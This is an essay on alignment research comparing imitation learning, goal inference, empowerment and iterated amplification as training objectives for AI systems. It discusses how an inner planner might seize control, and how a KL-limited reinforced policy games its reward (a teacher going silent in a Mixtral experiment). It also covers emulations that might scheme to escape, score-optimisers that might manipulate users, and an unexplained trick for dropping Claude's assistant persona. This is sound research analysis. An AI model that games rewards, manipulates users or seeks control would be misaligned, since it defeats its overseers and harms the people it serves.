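# Copying a person versus helping them: imitation and amplification as training objectives

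## What it means to copy a person and what it means to help one

Developers can train an AI system to do what a person would do, or they can train it to help that person get what they want. Researchers call the first kind of training imitation learning. The second has several names. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, perhaps described its goal most plainly on the podcast AXRP (2021), as an AI that is "trying to do what you want it to do".

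Copying a person and helping them often lead to the same action. A programmer who has typed half of a routine line would finish it in the usual way, and wants an assistant to do the same. The two aims lead to different actions when the person makes mistakes, when their habits conflict with their own values, or when the system has abilities or a role that they lack. And if a system acts in the person's place, it takes the choice away from them even when it correctly predicts what they would have chosen.

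### The terms and the two formulas

The principal is the person a system should serve. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word more broadly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic intends Claude to have, defines principals as everyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These include businesses that build on the model as well as the people who talk to it.

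A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. People have policies in this sense even if they couldn't write them down. A demonstration is a record of what someone did in a situation, used as training data. For example, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes a person steering a simulated character by keyboard or joystick while a program logs each state and the action that followed.

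A reward function assigns a numerical score to outcomes, and researchers use it to represent what somebody wants. Askell and colleagues list five things for Claude to attend to when it helps someone: the person's immediate desires, their final goals, standards they would not think to mention, their right to decide matters within their own purview, and their long-term wellbeing. A reward function is a crude representation because it has to combine all of these into one number.

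Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a system's policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. Suppose there are $N$ demonstrations, each pairing a situation $s_i$ with the action $a_i$ that the person took in it. The imitation objective is then to maximise the log-probability of the recorded actions:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

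The sum grows as the policy gives more probability to what the person did. If the demonstrations are independent, the probability of the whole record is a product of $N$ terms. We take logs for convenience, because this turns the product into a sum and the same $\theta$ maximises both. Santana presents this objective as the standard form of behavioural cloning for a finite set of actions, and notes that the method assumes the expert acts optimally, though the formula does not test that assumption.

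The helping objective is to maximise expected reward by the principal's own standard:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)} \big[ R_P(s, a) \big]$$

$R_P$ is the principal's reward function, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the policy's actions. The recorded actions $a_i$ no longer appear in the objective. They can be used only as evidence about $R_P$, which no developer can observe directly. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) draw a related contrast between learning "how" an expert solves a task and asking "why" the expert behaves that way. They add that an imitator is not generally supposed to outperform its expert. The helping objective doesn't have this limit, since a policy can score higher on $R_P$ than the principal would alone.

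### Ten lunches

Suppose a person orders salad six times and pastry four times over ten working days. Two readings fit this record equally well. On reading A, the person wants salad every day but lapses on four days. On reading B, the person wants variety and likes about this mix of salad and pastry.

Training a copy does not require deciding which reading is right. If $p$ is the probability of ordering salad, the imitation objective is $6 \log p + 4 \log(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.6$. A policy of ordering salad every day would score negative infinity, because it gives probability zero to the four observed choices that were not salad. The copy therefore orders salad with probability 0.6 each day, and in the long run it repeats the person's lapses, if they are lapses, at the same rate as the person.

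A goal-pursuing assistant has to choose between readings A and B, by inference or by asking. It orders salad every day if it chooses A, and six salads and four pastries if it chooses B.

An option-widening assistant handles the parts of the order that never vary, such as the address, payment and delivery time. It makes sure both dishes are available, then leaves the person to choose one and place the order.

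Some invented scores show how the policies compare. On reading A, a run scores one point for each salad. On reading B, a run with exactly six salads scores ten points, and the score drops by one for each salad above or below six.

| What happens over ten lunches | Score on A (salad daily) | Score on B (variety) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy: salad with probability 0.6 each day | 6 on average | 8.8 on average |
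| Assistant that settles on A: ten salads | 10 | 6 |
| Assistant that settles on B: six salads, four pastries | 6 | 10 |
| Option-widening assistant, and the person chooses as before | 6 | 10 |

Copying serves the person on reading B but fails them on reading A. The copy loses 1.2 points on reading B by chance, because independent draws at 0.6 often give five or seven salads in ten instead of six, and sometimes fewer or more. It falls short on reading A because it was trained to reproduce the person's four lapses in ten. The option-widening assistant does no better on reading A if the person keeps lapsing, but the person's own action still decides what arrives, which the scores don't measure. Putting the copy in charge is substitution, in which a system takes over a choice so that the principal's action stops affecting the result.

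Making a copy always take its most probable action does not make it follow the person's preferences, because this rule selects what the person did most often, which may not be what they prefer. In this record, the rule would order salad every day, which happens to fit reading A. If the person had lapsed six times instead of four, it would order pastry every day.

### Where current systems copy

Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that imitation was already a dominant way of training machine-learning systems, though few people described it that way. In his examples, object recognisers copied human labellers, translation programs copied translators, and transcription programs copied transcribers. The main exception he saw was reinforcement learning, which trains a system using a score for its actions.

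Large language models are first trained by imitation on a vast scale. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in books, articles, code and forum posts. This is the imitation objective, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), developers pretrain models because accurate prediction requires learning facts, reasoning and how people behave, not because they ultimately want predictive models. To continue a speech by Barack Obama well, a language model needs something like a model of Obama.

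Pretrained models can match human text closely. Perplexity measures how improbable a model rates a text, token by token. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that pretrained models give human dialogue nearly the same perplexity as their own output, as one would expect if they had learned the distribution of human writing.

But the people who supply this text are not the people the finished system will serve, whereas in the lunch example the demonstrator and the principal are the same person. A pretrained model copies many writers, and copying them accurately does not make it loyal to any particular person.

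The next stage is often supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, traditionally written by experts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as training a model to imitate expert behaviour and relate it closely to behavioural cloning. The training objective is the same as in the previous stage, but the demonstrators are more carefully chosen. The dataset can be small. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that used just 1,000 varied, high-quality pairs and achieved results comparable to those of much larger models.

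Code completion shows how copying people can differ from helping them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a familiar problem in which an assistant proposes a large block of code and the programmer accepts it, then has to repair the part that rested on a wrong assumption. The code is realistic but may solve a different problem from the one the programmer had in mind. The paper's remedy still uses imitation. It trains the assistant to reproduce code that people wrote, but only as far as the code stays predictable, so that the assistant stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. Training by imitation can therefore serve the aim of widening people's options, depending on which parts of the record a developer trains on.

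Digital twins come closest to the copy in the lunch example. A digital twin is a language model given data about one person so that it will answer or act as that person would. How well this works depends heavily on the data. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments covering 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, and measured how well language models predicted each response. They then added an interview before each transcript that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results. This made almost no difference to prediction, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 on Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. But a demographic profile contains far less information about a person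 than years of their messages and decisions, so the result is stronger evidence against twins built from brief profiles than against digital twins in general.

### Why deployed assistants are not pure copies

After imitation, developers usually train a model by reinforcement. The model produces a response, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Jiang and colleagues write the usual objective as

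$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ r(x, y) \big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

with an average over prompts $x$. Here $y$ is a response, $r$ is the score, and $\pi_0$ is the model as it stood before reinforcement. The KL term measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons for charging that price: it discourages the model from exploiting flaws in the score, and it protects the model's fluency.

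In the lunch example, the copy orders salad with probability 0.6, and we score salad 1 and pastry 0. If $\beta$ is very large, the best policy still orders salad about 60% of the time. This rises to about 80% at $\beta = 1$ and about 99% at $\beta = 0.25$. A deployed assistant also falls somewhere between copying and maximising. Developers write the score $r$ by hand or learn it from data, and it is only an estimate of the principal's own $R_P$. If the developers have assumed reading A and the person holds to reading B, more reinforcement makes the lunches worse.

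Measurements show that later training tends to move models away from copying people. Binz and colleagues compared pretrained models from three families with their later versions and found that the later versions predicted human responses less well in almost every direct comparison. The average effects were small (0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason), but within the Qwen family the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. More uniform answers could explain part of this, but Binz and colleagues tested the explanation and concluded that uniformity alone does not account for it. The aim of the later training matters more than whether a model has had any. Centaur, a model whose later training consisted of human responses from such experiments, predicted people better than before, by 0.28, even on tasks it had not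 trained on.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers rewarded models for predicting a person's next turn in a conversation, with another language model as judge. The rewards rose throughout training, while the probability the models gave to what people actually said fell.

It is less clear whether the result is still a copy of something. Marks and colleagues think that later training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a pretrained model can simulate. On that view, a deployed assistant still imitates a character, but the character is not a real person. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) points out that later training typically adjusts only the Assistant's side of the dialogue, and reports that models become better at distinguishing text they are producing from text they are reading. Anthropic's *persona selection model* raises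 the worry that the simulated-character view may not last, because longer and more intensive training after pretraining could make AI systems less like simulated characters.

### Two senses of "amplification", and four positions

People often contrast amplification with imitation, but "amplification" has two senses. In the broad sense, amplifying a person means increasing what they can achieve by their own standards. In the narrow sense, it refers to Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, a technical scheme in which a person works through hard questions with the help of AI models, and the next model learns to copy the person working with that help. Each round of the scheme can itself involve imitation. Someone may therefore favour iterated amplification and still object to systems that guess people's goals.

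Researchers have defended four positions on what to train for:

- Copy the person as they are, an approach whose safety Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend.
- Copy the person as they would be with more time and more help, as in iterated amplification.
- Infer the person's goal and assist with it, as in an assistance game, a model in which person and assistant share one reward function that only the person knows at the start.
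- Widen what the person can do without guessing the goal, as Ellis and colleagues try to do by raising empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions influence what happens next.

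## The case for copying: a faithful copy does only what the person would do

The simplest of the four positions is to copy the person as they are. Its main appeal is that the copy would not do things the person wouldn't do. People tire, settle for good enough and care what others think of them, and hardly anyone wants humanity to end. A system that acts as a person would has the same limits, without anyone having to write them down as rules or infer what the person values.

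In a 2019 online discussion, *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described one way to copy people. Researchers would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and audio files, and record what they typed in response. The people could be happy volunteers who earnestly tried to follow instructions. The researchers would train a model to predict the keystrokes, stop when it was accurate enough, and run many copies of it much faster than people work. Cohen hoped that enough of these fast copies could keep anyone from building a more dangerous kind of AI.

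### What nobody has ever done

Cohen and Hutter defended the position more fully in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. They argue only that an advanced imitator would very likely not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever had such control, and very few people would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from a human on both counts, which would make it a very poor imitator.

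Much of the case for copying is that more training makes an imitator more like a person. It makes a reinforcement learner better at getting reward, and Cohen and Hutter think that a sufficiently competent long-term planner could plausibly cause extinction. The imitation objective can heavily penalize even a small probability on an action the person never took. Suppose a copy gives such an action probability 0.001 in each of a million recorded situations. Its total log-probability for the record is about 1,000 lower than that of an otherwise identical copy that leaves the action out, so it makes the record about $e^{1000}$ times less likely. Training tends to remove errors with penalties that large. But the penalty applies only in situations like those in the record, and most of the serious disagreement about copying concerns situations outside it.

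A commenter who agreed with the conclusion of Cohen and Hutter's paper raised one such objection. The commenter argued that nobody has taken control of everyone because nobody has been able to, so the fact that it hasn't happened is no evidence about what people would do if they could. The commenter added that plenty of people want wealth and power. Another participant replied that people's desire for more wealth weakens long before the point of world domination, and that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would also gain it gradually. The commenter agreed that a copy would probably share the weakening desire, but said people gain power gradually because they can't gain it faster.

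The objection succeeds against the historical half of the argument, because no demonstrator has ever been in the position of a copy that runs a thousand times faster than its original, in thousands of instances. Cohen and Hutter can still say that very few people would accept extinction. That claim about human motives is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a tyrant who keeps everyone alive.

### A planner inside the predictor

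Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator would be dangerous anyway. Most of these involve some part of the imitator that hijacks its behaviour for ends of its own. They trace what they call the Attention Director argument to a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk:

1. Imitating a person means predicting what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and what to think about.
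3. Those decisions serve a goal, which is an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are best served by first taking control of humanity and its resources.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will recognise this and do it.

Cohen and Hutter think that step 4 is too loose, because it is most plausible for long-term goals and a prediction is over quickly. Their main reply is about how the attention-directing part would model the effects of its choices, which it must do to pursue any goal. In model N, its choices affect only the computation that produces the current prediction. In model M, they also control a physical computer on Earth, through which they can affect the outside world. Engineers build computers so that a running calculation changes nothing outside until it produces its output, so both models fit everything that has happened so far, and N is simpler. A planner that believes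 N has no reason to try to seize anything, because it believes its choices can't affect the outside world.

Cohen and Hutter accept that a good predictor of humans must already know a great deal about Earth, including its computers, but model M needs more than this knowledge. Choosing between actions means evaluating some that the planner will not take, and a description of Earth includes only the action it does take. To evaluate the others, model M needs additional machinery that changes the state of one particular computer inside the description and works out what follows. Hardware does sometimes leak, so that a calculation affects its surroundings by accident, but before the planner first exploited such a leak, it would have no evidence that it could.

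This reply depends on the inner planner having no experience of affecting the world and no use for such experience. That is reasonable for a system that only ever predicts, but much less so for a network that developers go on to train by reinforcement on long tasks, where the score depends on what its actions did outside the computer. That training gives the network evidence that it can affect the world and rewards it for using that evidence.

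### Whether perfect planning is simpler than human planning

The Simplicity of Optimality argument comes from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a shorter description than "achieve X as a human would", because the human version includes people's habits and shortcuts. An imitator that favours short descriptions may therefore model some human actions as optimal pursuit of X. In a similar situation, it will then pursue X optimally, and for many goals the optimal plan begins with taking over.

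Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all of its data. A model in which people act like people in most contexts, but like perfect planners in a few special ones, is "curiously cumbersome". No one has ever planned optimally in the sense that the argument requires. Even people who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, or manufacture ever smaller chips, do nothing like taking over the world to make sure they succeed. It is also unclear how developers could build a dataset of purely optimal actions, since people generally can't recognise them.

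Krueger had already answered an earlier version of this reply in the *Just Imitate Humans?* discussion. Cohen had argued there that a predictor would immediately discard the hypothesis of a superhuman planner, because the people in the data never do what such a planner would do. Krueger called this "a very good argument" without fully accepting it. In Krueger's view, a neural network learns partly through sudden insights. It might discover planning in general first and only later learn that humans plan within limits, using certain heuristics, and the period between the two would be dangerous.

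How much the window matters depends on what the half-trained network can do. During ordinary pretraining, a program scores each prediction and nobody acts on it. The danger would come from stopping pretraining too early, or from training the half-trained network on something other than imitation. Like Cohen and Hutter, *Foom & Doom 2* argues that language-model pretraining is safer than reinforcement learning, even though its author expects alignment to be very hard.

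### When a model of a person becomes the person

Cohen and Hutter recommend copying because they think it is safe. Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, suggests that there may be no good alternative. Suppose someone scans your brain and runs a faster emulation of it on a computer. The emulation gets more thinking done than you do, and it probably wants good things for you, since you want them for yourself. Wyeth takes this as proof that a more capable agent can in principle be aligned with a less capable one, and proposes that it is essentially the only example. The proposal has four parts:

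- *Weak sufficiency*: a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. Wyeth is confident of this.
- *Strong sufficiency*: near-perfect alignment is possible, even with an emulation that acts purely for its original's sake. Wyeth thinks this is roughly true of some people and false of others.
- *Weak necessity*: in practice, it is very difficult to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person except around an emulation of that person.
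- *Strong necessity*: it is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation. Wyeth calls this a very strong claim but finds it reasonably plausible.

The necessity claims matter most for the choice between copying and helping. Wyeth expects that if the assistant in an assistance game ever works well across a wide range of tasks, it will be because it bases its decisions on an extremely detailed model of the person. The model could still omit details such as how the person bends their wrist when flossing. A crude model, or a single question, could settle whether someone wants salad every day, but choosing their medical treatment or spending a fortune on their behalf takes a far more detailed model. A model detailed enough for every task would be close to an emulation. If that is right, inferring a person's goals and copying the person lead to much the same result.

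Wyeth offers no proof, and says that a theorem showing that an aligned agent must contain a model of its principal would be very interesting. Wyeth accepts one potential counterexample, that a completely selfless altruist might be aligned with other altruists without emulating any of them. One commenter pointed out that the necessity claim relies on the disputed view that a person's values are too complex to evaluate without running the person's mind. If there are facts about how to turn vague wishes into definite preferences, an emulation might be worse at finding them than some other system. The claim seems weakest when the person is alive and available, since a lawyer with a limited model of a client can still serve the client well by asking at the right moments.

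### Predicting a person is harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, disputes the assumption made so far that a system trained to predict someone will come to work like them. A web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. With primes of a few hundred digits, a computer can still write the line easily, but no known method lets an ordinary computer predict the factors in a practical amount of time.

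Yudkowsky thinks that much of human writing is, to some degree, harder to predict than to write. People spend hours on a passage that the model must predict word by word, including their mistakes. A mind that could give a 20% chance to the next nonsense word someone invents would have to know that person extraordinarily well. It could also play them convincingly, as an actress plays a part, but it would be cleverer than they are. Because the training task is different from being a human, and harder, Yudkowsky would be surprised if the resulting systems thought as humans do.

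A commenter objected that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly tells us little about how a limited system will do it. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and there is no limit to how hard it is to do that perfectly. Random errors are not worth the computation needed to predict them. For systematic errors, the most efficient method may be to reproduce the process that caused them, which is what a copy should do. Yudkowsky replied that he wrote the essay to correct a simpler mistake, the belief that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. The commenter agreed that this belief is wrong. A dialogue called *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* also examines the actress comparison. One character says that predicting a conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk. The other asks why the same reasoning wouldn't show, falsely, that a system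 can predict the answers to modular arithmetic without doing modular arithmetic.

Yudkowsky's examples refute the idea that imitation is limited to human ability, but they don't show what happens inside the model. That depends on which method of prediction requires the fewest resources from the network. In the examples where emulation would be hopeless, such as factoring the product of two large primes, current training would not produce a superhuman predictor either.

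Wyeth accepts a more technical version of the objection. Running a brain simulation once gives one sample of what the person might do, but training needs probabilities, because the record shows only the action the person happened to take. Estimating a probability of one in a thousand to within about a tenth of its value would take roughly 100,000 runs. Training therefore favors predictors that use a more efficient method than simulation, and that method might not behave like the person in new situations.

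Wyeth's answer is to make prediction easier by giving the learner recordings of the person's brain activity and other biological measurements. If what the learner observed fully determined the person's next action, one run of the simulation would predict it, and a smarter learner would predict no better. The learner might instead read off a decision the person had already made, so the trainers would supply older and older recordings as training went on. They would also train from scratch instead of starting with a large pretrained model, so that a faulty copy at least wouldn't begin much smarter than the person.

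None of this exists yet, and Wyeth acknowledges that it could fail. The recordings would have to let the learner model only the person, without also modeling the rest of the world. The copy would have to stay faithful in unfamiliar situations and as it keeps learning. A commenter doubted that this is tractable, because machine-learning researchers have long struggled to make models reliable outside their training data.

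Efficiency is a further problem for copying in any form. A participant in the *Just Imitate Humans?* discussion pointed out that an agent pursuing a goal can ignore whatever is irrelevant to it, while a copy also has to reproduce the person's biases and quirks. Cohen replied that a copy has to model people only in the situations they will be in, and that anything capable of taking over the world would need a good model of human strategy too, but conceded the participant's point for tasks like chess. Wyeth expects copies to scale worse than large pretrained models further trained with reinforcement learning, probably by more than a constant factor. Running copies faster, or giving them help as in iterated amplification, might make up some of the difference.

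### Copying as a restraint on reinforcement

Wyeth doubts that imitation by very large neural networks is safe by default, and points to a more pessimistic paper by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and a colleague (2024), *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. It studies the KL penalty, which holds a reinforced system near the imitator it started from in the hope of keeping its behaviour close to a human's. The paper shows that a system held close to the imitator may still behave very differently from the human.

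A single choice is enough to see why. Say that the person never takes action X, and the imitator, which hasn't enough data to be sure of that, gives X a probability of 0.001. Imitation training would count this as nearly perfect:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) = -\log 0.999 \approx 0.001$$

Reinforcement then produces a policy that always takes X. Its distance from the imitator is

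$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) = \log 1000 \approx 6.9$$

which a moderate penalty can permit if the reward is high enough. The distance from the policy to the person is infinite, since the person never takes X at all.

The main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis about how the person behaves has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts actions that pursue the reward as effectively as possible. Until that event happens, both fit the record equally well, so the predictor can give the plain hypothesis more weight only because it is shorter. If the variant needs $\Delta$ extra bits, its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the plain hypothesis. With $\Delta = 20$, that is about one millionth,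 and a reinforced policy can switch to the variant permanently while adding only about 14 nats of KL divergence in total. More data hardly helps, because there are always events that have not yet happened, and the length of the simplest description of one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the open language model Mixtral. It wrote the student's lines in a conversation, while a reinforced policy wrote the teacher's and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The policy had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for the whole conversation, measured from the unreinforced Mixtral. It learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student often said nothing back, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum. Starting the silence used most of the budget, and continuing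 it used little. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the unreinforced teacher in 89% of comparisons with the budget-20 policy and in 85% with the budget-10 policy. A budget of 10 lets a policy adopt behaviour as rare as roughly one in 22,000 conversations in the imitator. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations looks like this silent one.

The harm in the experiment was mild, and the theorem describes a predictor that no one could build. But the result is in tension with the reply to Krueger. A person who acts normally until some event, and then like a perfect planner, is the kind of cumbersome model that Cohen and Hutter dismissed, yet here even an ideal predictor can't entirely discard it. The two papers are consistent, because a one-in-a-million hypothesis is nearly harmless when a copy just samples its next action but dangerous when an optimiser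 is searching for it. Sampling is less reassuring if people plan to run millions of copies. The case for copying also doesn't apply to assistants whose developers have trained an imitator further with reinforcement learning, which includes most of those in use.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of hypotheses about the person that are still credible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of the person is in the set, a policy close to this imitator can't be far from the person. In theory, the requests for help also die away over time. There is no practical way to compute such an imitator yet.

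### Whether a faithful copy would work for its original

Even a faithful copy that never endangers humanity may not serve the person it copies. It will repeat their mistakes, and if it lacks their abilities, it may fail at things they do easily, a problem that Christiano raises in *Against mimicry*. A less familiar problem arises when the copying goes well.

Many desires refer to the person who has them. Wyeth wants to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, which is different from wanting someone to solve them. Ordinary self-interest has the same form. When a woman always books herself the window seat, she is both the one choosing and the one who sits there. The record of her choices therefore fits a policy of getting the seat for her and a policy of getting it for whoever is choosing, much as the ten lunches fitted two readings. The imitation objective scores both policies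 the same. The difference doesn't matter for a program that orders lunch and doesn't eat, but it could matter for an emulation, which would remember her home and her children as its own.

Wyeth allows that some emulations might scheme against their originals. One that had to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over the original's life, which it would see as taking back its own. Wyeth wouldn't treat an emulation that way and doesn't expect to be betrayed by one, but that depends on Wyeth's character. Someone who would exploit a copy of themselves has reason to fear it, because the copy would be just as willing to exploit them.

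Even a friendly copy would drift from its original, because it has different experiences from the moment it starts, and more of them if it runs faster. To go on serving the original, it would have to keep studying her. Wyeth suspects that under most conditions near-perfect alignment would eventually decay into caring about her a little, or in some cases even less. One commenter doubted that even a version of oneself from ten years ago shares one's present values. Others worried that people might copy someone ruthless, since a perfect copy would be ruthless too, and that owners could do anything they liked to emulations on private servers. In response, Wyeth proposes copying many people and having the copies enforce norms on each other, as people do now.

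Copying Cohen's volunteers avoids the conflict between copy and original, because nobody asks the copies to serve the volunteers. The volunteers earnestly follow instructions, and good copies would do the same for whoever gives the instructions. But developers are then copying helpers instead of the principal, so how well the copies serve the principal depends on how well the volunteers would have understood what the principal wanted.

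## Copying a person who has more time and more help

A plain copy of a person repeats their mistakes and does little that they couldn't do themselves. One way to improve on it is to keep the imitation objective but change the demonstrator, so that the system copies the person as they would be with more time and help. If the person in the ten lunches example wants salad every day but sometimes lapses, this kind of copy should lapse less often, because someone who stops to think about lunch is less likely to grab the pastry.

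Nobody has recordings of what people would do with far more time than they really had. Christiano's iterated amplification produces such recordings gradually. A more recent proposal doesn't use recordings and instead has a language model guess what those people would do.

### Building the demonstrations round by round

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with tasks that are too large for one person to do or even judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Developers could train a model on how transit systems turn out, but each result takes about ten years. They could instead reward something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system optimized hard enough for that score may learn to manipulate the users.

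In iterated amplification, a person answers the big question with help from copies of the model in training. The person might ask one copy to estimate the costs, another to look for risks, and another to work out which neighbourhoods each design would serve badly. The person then weighs the answers and reaches a verdict. The model is trained to give the same verdict without the intermediate steps, and the person gets help from copies of the improved model in the next round.

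Suppose the person has one hour per question and may put five sub-questions to the model.

| Round | How the person answers | Hours of work behind each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alone, because the untrained model produces nonsense | 1 |
| 2 | With five answers from the round-1 model | 1 + 5 × 1 = 6 |
| 3 | With five answers from the round-2 model | 1 + 5 × 6 = 31 |
| 4 | With five answers from the round-3 model | 1 + 5 × 31 = 156 |

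Drawing the work as a tree gives the same total. One person delegates to five, who delegate to 25, who delegate to 125. At one hour each, that is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 hours of work. Nobody has to run the whole tree, because the person in round 4 works for one hour and gets five quick answers from a model that has learned to imitate 31 hours of work. If every model copied its round perfectly, three more levels would bring the total to 19,531 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

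*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, puts the loop into symbols:

$$A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distil}\big(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A_n)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the person and $A_n$ is the current model. Amplify combines the person with many copies of the model, and Distil trains a faster model to imitate the combination.

Ajeya Cotra's explainer, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Its neural network suggests moves, a search uses those suggestions to look ahead and find better moves, and the network then learns to predict what the search would find. Go has rules that determine who won, but nothing comparable determines which transit design is better. Christiano and colleagues point out that the only standard is in how the person splits up the question and combines the answers, which includes value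 judgements such as how much cost matters compared with reliability. The model learns to copy those judgements even when they are bad.

Continuing the tree forever gives an ideal called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Alex Zhu explains it in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. A man named Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano proposed HCH as a precise definition of a person's judgement after as much reflection as they could want. The trained models need not think like the tree, however, because training rewards them only for their answers.

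### A test with programs in place of people

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to predict where a given item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. To find where an item is after 20 shuffles, you can ask where it is after 10, then ask where an item in that position goes after 10 more. A short program split the questions this way instead of a person, so the experiments couldn't show whether people can do the same with real problems.

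The models learned all five tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, though they used about twice as much computation per question. They needed far less expert input, between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, because a second network soon learned to imitate that program. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

Accuracy fell at each level. The model was always less accurate than the combination it was copying, and the combination was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level down, because it needed several correct sub-answers at once. In a made-up example where every answer needs two correct sub-answers, each level adds a new 1% chance of error, and errors never cancel out, accuracy would fall from 99% for two or three shuffles to 97% for four to seven, and to 73% for 32 to 63.

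The toy problems had some protection against this. When sub-answers were inconsistent, the splitting program could return a question mark instead of a wrong answer, and the trainers moved on to larger problems only after the model matched at least 85% of its training answers. A transit planner has fewer such checks, because an underestimate of how many people need a night bus doesn't contradict anything else in the report.

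### Having a model imagine the extra time

*LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants*, a 2025 post, applies the same idea to language models without building up the recordings. Its author worries that developers train chatbots to think of themselves as separate beings with their own personalities and goals. An amplifier would instead predict what the user would have produced with more time, energy or resources. If you ask for an essay on the Civil War, it predicts the essay you would write after several hours of research. If you ask it to book a Thai restaurant you'll love, it predicts what you would do to reserve a table after choosing carefully. The author admits that "How are you doing?" is hard to treat this way.

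How safe this is depends on which extra resources the model has to imagine. The post describes a ladder of four cases, using the example of someone who wants to write fiction:

1. The user works alone for a few hours and writes a short story. This could easily happen, so the prediction can be right or wrong, but the story will be no better than the user's own.
2. The user spends a whole year on it. This could happen in principle but probably never will.
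3. The user also has money. With $1,000 they might take a writing class and hire an editor, and with $1 million they could have a film made. The model now has to predict the people they hire, who have goals of their own and may deceive the user.
4. The user does nothing except describe what they want, and a helpful assistant does all the work for free. This is the ordinary chatbot, and the author thinks that no fact about the world settles how such a being would behave.

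The author claims that the target becomes less well defined at each rung. This is convincing for the two ends of the ladder but less so for the middle. People often hire editors, but nobody spends a year on one email to their manager, which is the post's own example of a second-rung request that makes little sense. The target seems to become less well defined as the imagined situation gets further from anything people do, whichever resource the model adds.

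The post places iterated amplification on the second rung, but the scheme largely avoids the problem with the email. In each round, a real person actually spends an hour with the answers, and trainers can record what the person decides. But the person has only that hour and five short reports, and may decide differently than they would after a year.

The author tried the idea once, to write the post itself. The author used a trick from someone known as Janus to get Claude Opus 4 to drop its assistant character, then gave it some past writing and a rough outline and had it predict the finished post. The drafts sounded much more like the author than the assistant's usual drafts. The author thought they saved a decent amount of time, but still edited them significantly, combined several and wrote some parts from scratch. A commenter suspected that Claude was still the assistant, playing the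 part of a model without that character, and suggested checking whether its random numbers were as unevenly distributed as a chatbot's usually are. The trial is an anecdote about one writer and one post, and it stays near the bottom of the ladder because the author could have written the post alone.

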